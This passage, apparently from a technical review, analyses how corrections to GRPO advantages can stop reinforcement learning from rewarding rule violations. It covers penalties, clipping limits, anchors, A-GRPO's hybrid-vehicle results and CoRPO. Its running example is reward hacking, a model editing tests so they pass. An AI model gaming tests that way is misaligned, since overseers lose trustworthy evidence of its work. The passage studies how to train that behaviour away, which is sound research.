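Ordinary GRPO advantages add up to zero, so the downward push on some attempts in a group balances the upward push on others. With K at 3, the advantages in the running group add up to −9, and training pushes the group down as a whole. The compliant attempts also lose the increase in advantage that a penalty in the reward gave them. The advantages of C4 and C5 stay at −1.38 however large K is, whereas a reward penalty above 1.23 made them positive. A bonus raises the total instead, so the bonus from Hu and colleagues can push a whole group up when every answer in it is correct.

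Subtracting K from violators after normalisation means that a group's values no longer sum to zero. A developer could restore the zero sum by then subtracting the new group mean. If the attempts come from exactly the distribution that training updates, skipping this second step leaves the average direction of the penalty's push unchanged but makes it 8/7 as strong in groups of eight. It also changes which groups supply the pressure to comply. Groups of eight violators supply some of it when the new mean isn't subtracted, but mixed groups supply all of it when the mean is subtracted.

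In practice, the software that generates the attempts often samples from a different distribution than the one the training update uses. For example, it may sample from only the 20 most probable next tokens, while the update uses the model's probabilities for all of them. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that under this mismatch, a shift in all the advantages changes the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the next token. A positive shift moves the model towards the truncated distribution and lowers entropy, while a negative shift moves it away, towards rare tokens that the sampler never picks, and raises entropy. A negative shift can be self-reinforcing, because each update gives the rare tokens more probability, which strengthens the effect of the next update.

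Experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model agree with the proof. Entropy changed in proportion to the shift under truncated sampling and hardly changed under exact sampling. Making four clipped updates from each batch, instead of one, amplified the drift sevenfold. When a 9-billion-parameter model from an earlier run was trained for ten more steps, removing the shift gave accuracy 8.2 points higher than leaving it in, and applying the sampler's truncation in the training update gave accuracy 8.8 points higher. Neither correction helped under exact sampling.

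Wang and colleagues studied shifts caused by the treatment of overlong answers, but a rule-breaking penalty applied to finished advantages produces the same kind of shift, and it can be large. With K at 3, the average advantage in the running group is about −1.1, while the largest average they mention for the 2-billion-parameter model is +0.30, though the scales differ somewhat because they didn't divide by the spread. A developer who corrects finished advantages should therefore make the two distributions match. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one way to do this for agents, which is to record the tokens that the sampler considered and reuse the same set in the update.

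The other option is to make the advantages sum to zero again, but the result depends on the method. Subtracting the new group mean reduces each violator's penalty to K(1 − f), where K is the original penalty and f is the fraction of attempts that break the rule. This penalty still has no upper limit, but it falls to zero when every attempt breaks the rule. *ERPO* (2026) adjusts the advantages of individual tokens, then subtracts the new mean and divides by the new spread so that a model can't inflate its total advantage without limit. Dividing by the spread after applying a penalty would limit the penalty's size again.

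### A condition that puts every violator last

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines a penalty in the reward with further corrections to the advantage. The method, A-GRPO, trains a controller for a simulated hybrid vehicle. The controller makes 3,605 decisions per trip, such as whether to run the engine and at what power. At the end of the trip, the battery's charge must be within 0.002 of 0.55, where 1 is full.

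For each decision, A-GRPO adds up the rewards still to come on that trip, then normalises this total against the totals at the same moment on the other trips. Call the result Â. The final advantage is

A = Â − K·x − K_c·d + s·(1 − v)

Here x is the violation signal, which measures how far the final charge lies outside the permitted band, in units of the 0.002 tolerance and up to a cap. d is the distance from the target, in the same units but capped at 1, so K_c also encourages compliant trips to finish near the centre of the band. Compliant trips get a fixed bonus s. The algorithm raises K by 1% after each batch in which fewer than 99% of trips comply, and lowers it by 0.5% otherwise, within set limits.

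Rownak and colleagues prove that compliant trips come out ahead if

K > 2 · max|Â| / min(x)

where max|Â| is the largest normalised advantage in the batch, ignoring signs, and min(x) is the signal of the mildest violation. The proof compares one compliant trip with one violator:

1. The violator loses K·x, which the compliant trip doesn't.
2. The compliant trip also gets the bonus s and loses no more than the violator through K_c. Both differences can only help it, so the proof leaves them out.
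3. Before these corrections, the violator can lead by at most 2·max|Â|. That happens when its normalised advantage is as high as possible and the compliant trip's is as low as possible.
4. Under the condition, K·x is greater than this lead even for the mildest violator, so the compliant trip finishes ahead.

The theorem is about the average advantages of the two classes, but the proof establishes the same order for every pair of one compliant and one violating trip. The condition also makes every violating trip's advantage negative, even if no trip complies, because a violating trip starts with at most max|Â| and loses more than twice that.

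Dividing by min(x) is a weakness because a trip that barely misses the band has a signal close to zero, so K would have to be very large. A yes-or-no rule such as "do not edit the tests" avoids this problem because the signal is 1 for every violator.

### What happened with the hybrid vehicle

Rownak and colleagues trained A-GRPO with four random seeds and compared it with three seeds of PPO-Lagrangian, the learned-penalty method from the NAVSIM driving experiments. Over the last fifth of training, an average of 75.4% of A-GRPO's trips ended inside the band, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. A-GRPO's seeds ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, so none came near the 99% target. Its average cost was within 3.7% of the best achievable.

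The difference between the methods is large, but it may not be due only to the corrections to the advantage. A-GRPO also omits PPO's second network, and omitting it may help a lot over 3,605 steps. Its settings also came from a search on one of the four seeds, though with untuned settings that seed still reached 58.1%, about twice the PPO-Lagrangian average.

The search also produced evidence against strict separation. K reached its cap of 0.10 by about update 200 and stayed there. Raising the cap to 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 made the results steadily worse. Increasing the bonus s from 0.5 to 1.0 made the policy collapse. Rownak and colleagues explain that a bonus of 1.0 is about as large as the standard deviation of the normalised advantages, so whether a trip complied dominates the ordering and its cost hardly matters. The weight on distance from the target, K_c, also had a best value, with compliance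 of 51.1% at 0.01, 75.0% at 0.10 and 57.3% at 0.15. All these runs used a single seed.

A K of 0.10 can hardly have met the condition in the proof for most of training, even allowing for a safeguard in the normalisation that would relax the condition by shrinking the advantages when trips are nearly identical. Normalised advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so at least one of them is 1 or more in size, and K·min(x) has to exceed 2. Even the trip with the smallest violation would then have to miss the band by more than 20 tolerances, which means a final charge below 0.508 or above 0.592. By update 200, the average error was already less than one tolerance.

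Rownak and colleagues accept that the condition is conservative. They think the penalty in the reward had already lowered the violators' normalised advantages, leaving less for K to correct. This is plausible because the weight of that penalty stayed near its cap of 350. In tests that varied this weight alone, compliance was 39.8% at 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000. The bonus probably mattered too. It puts compliant trips ahead by 0.5, while K at its cap takes only 0.1 from a violator for each tolerance outside the band. For any violation smaller than five tolerances, the bonus therefore had a larger effect than K.

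These results don't show that strict separation would also fail for "do not edit the tests". Whether a trip ends just inside or just outside the band depends partly on random variation in thousands of small decisions, so a heavy penalty for a near miss punishes driving that was mostly good, whereas editing a test is a distinct action. The collapse may also have come from the uncentred bonus, because a bonus of 1.0 adds 0.9 to the average advantage when 90% of trips comply. Repeating the run with the batch average subtracted would help separate the two explanations.

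### Limits on the advantage

A developer can also leave the rewards alone and forbid advantages with the wrong sign. Niu and colleagues do this in RLRR, where a correct answer could otherwise get a negative advantage for ranking low in a strong group:

correct answer: A becomes max(A, lower limit)

incorrect answer: A becomes min(A, upper limit)

They set the limits to −0.001 and +0.001, which are practically zero.

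For a rule, compliance takes the place of correctness. With a penalty of 0.5 in the reward, attempts V1 and V2 have advantages of +0.10 after division by the spread. Capping violators' advantages at zero reduces both to 0, so training no longer reinforces them but doesn't discourage them either. They still rank above C3 (−0.31) and above C4 and C5 (both −1.15).

Adding a minimum advantage of 0 for compliant attempts raises C3, C4 and C5 to 0, where they tie with V1 and V2, so no violator outranks a compliant attempt. However, the eight advantages now add up to +2.4, so training pushes the group up as a whole and no longer discourages poor work that follows the rule.

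The limit does less when every attempt in a group is a violation, because it stops the direct reward for violations but can't teach the model to comply. Suppose all eight attempts edit the tests, and four pass everything while the other four pass 60%. All eight receive the same penalty, so it cancels, leaving advantages of +1 and −1, which the limit changes to 0 and −1. Training then makes only the less successful violations less likely. The probability they lose goes to everything else the model might do, and for a model that nearly always edits the tests, most of that is more successful editing.

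### Anchors outside the group

When every answer in a group violates a constraint, the algorithm needs a reference point that doesn't depend on the group to discourage them all. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add one in MDP-GRPO, where each formatting instruction is a constraint and the reward r is the share of constraints an answer meets.

The second reference point is an imaginary answer that meets each constraint with a probability of one half. With C constraints, its reward would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√C). Measuring a real answer against it gives

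δ = 2√C · (r − 0.5)

With four constraints, an answer that meets all of them gets +2 and one that meets none gets −2, whatever the other answers did. The algorithm then mixes this number with the ordinary group-relative advantage z:

A = 0.8·z + 0.2·δ

If all eight answers meet every constraint, z is zero and each answer gets +0.4, while if none meets any, each gets −0.4. Ordinary GRPO gives zero in both cases. The full method also samples answers at several temperatures (degrees of randomness) and passes z and δ through a function that limits their size and gives negative values more weight.

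The table shows the share of prompts on which the trained models met every constraint, with groups of eight.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | With the second anchor | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, IFEval | 62.4% | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B, own test set | 29.0% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2B, FollowBench | 53.2% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3B, IFEval | 58.5% | 62.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3B, own test set | 24.8% | 24.9% | 25.2% |
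| Llama 3B, FollowBench | 58.9% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

The anchor alone added 2 to 4 points in four of the six comparisons and almost nothing in the other two. With groups of four, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.5, so the benefit isn't reliable. Part of the benefit may come from the anchor's fixed scale, because dividing by 1/(2√C) instead of the group's spread stops tiny differences from becoming large advantages. This would help even in mixed groups.

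An anchor at 0.5 is too lenient for a hard constraint, which the model must never break. An answer that meets three of four constraints gets a δ of +1, so if all eight answers in a group do this, all eight get a positive advantage. If they all broke the hard constraint, training reinforces the violation. The anchor has to be between the highest reward a violating answer can get and the lowest reward a compliant attempt can get.

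CoRPO, by Garg and colleagues, subtracts the group's mean reward or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher, from each reward. The threshold is the lowest reward that counts as correct, so a failed attempt always has a negative advantage. To apply this to a rule, suppose task scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty for a violation is 1.1 and the threshold is 0. Every violator's reward is then at most −0.1, so its advantage is negative in every group. With the group mean alone, the penalty would have to exceed 7 to guarantee this in a group of eight.

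Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training 8-billion-parameter models to judge which of two answers is correct. In one early batch under ordinary GRPO, 18% of the attempts failed but still got a positive advantage. CoRPO prevents this, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. CoRPO models trained on coding scored 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO models. When trained on mathematics, CoRPO models scored 1.5 points lower than GRPO models on mathematics and 0.2 points higher on coding.

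A fixed anchor can also do harm. When Niu and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed number, accuracy dropped significantly and training became unstable. As the model improves, CoRPO uses the group mean instead of its threshold for more samples, from about 30% early in training to 80% by the end. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also tried moving their anchor halfway from the group mean to a perfect score. The model's entropy rose sharply and its reward fell. Wang and colleagues' result would predict this, since an anchor above the group mean makes the average advantage negative, and the sampler was truncated.

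### Order, sign and level

The corrections differ in what they guarantee for a group of eight under a yes-or-no rule.

| Correction | Are violators last in a mixed group? | Can a violator's advantage be positive? | When all eight break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| K above 4, subtracted from the advantage | yes | no | all negative |
| Upper limit of zero for violators | not always | no | the best get zero, the rest stay negative |
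| MDP-GRPO's anchor at 0.5 | not always | yes | depends on how many other constraints they meet |

Of the three corrections, only A-GRPO's fixes the order, and a large enough K also fixes the sign and the level. It does so by applying the strongest push, the setting that failed in the hybrid vehicle. A limit is gentler because it never creates a large advantage, but it leaves a successful violation unpunished. An outside anchor is the most useful addition when most groups contain only violators, provided that the developer sets it above every violator's reward.

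A developer can get all three guarantees without a large K by combining a common floor with CoRPO's threshold. With the floor at −0.1 and the threshold at 0, every violator ranks last in a mixed group and gets an advantage of −0.1 or lower in any group. This works only if training doesn't divide by the group's spread, which is zero when all eight attempts get the floor. The average advantage is also negative in such groups, so the sampler and the training update still need to use the same distribution.
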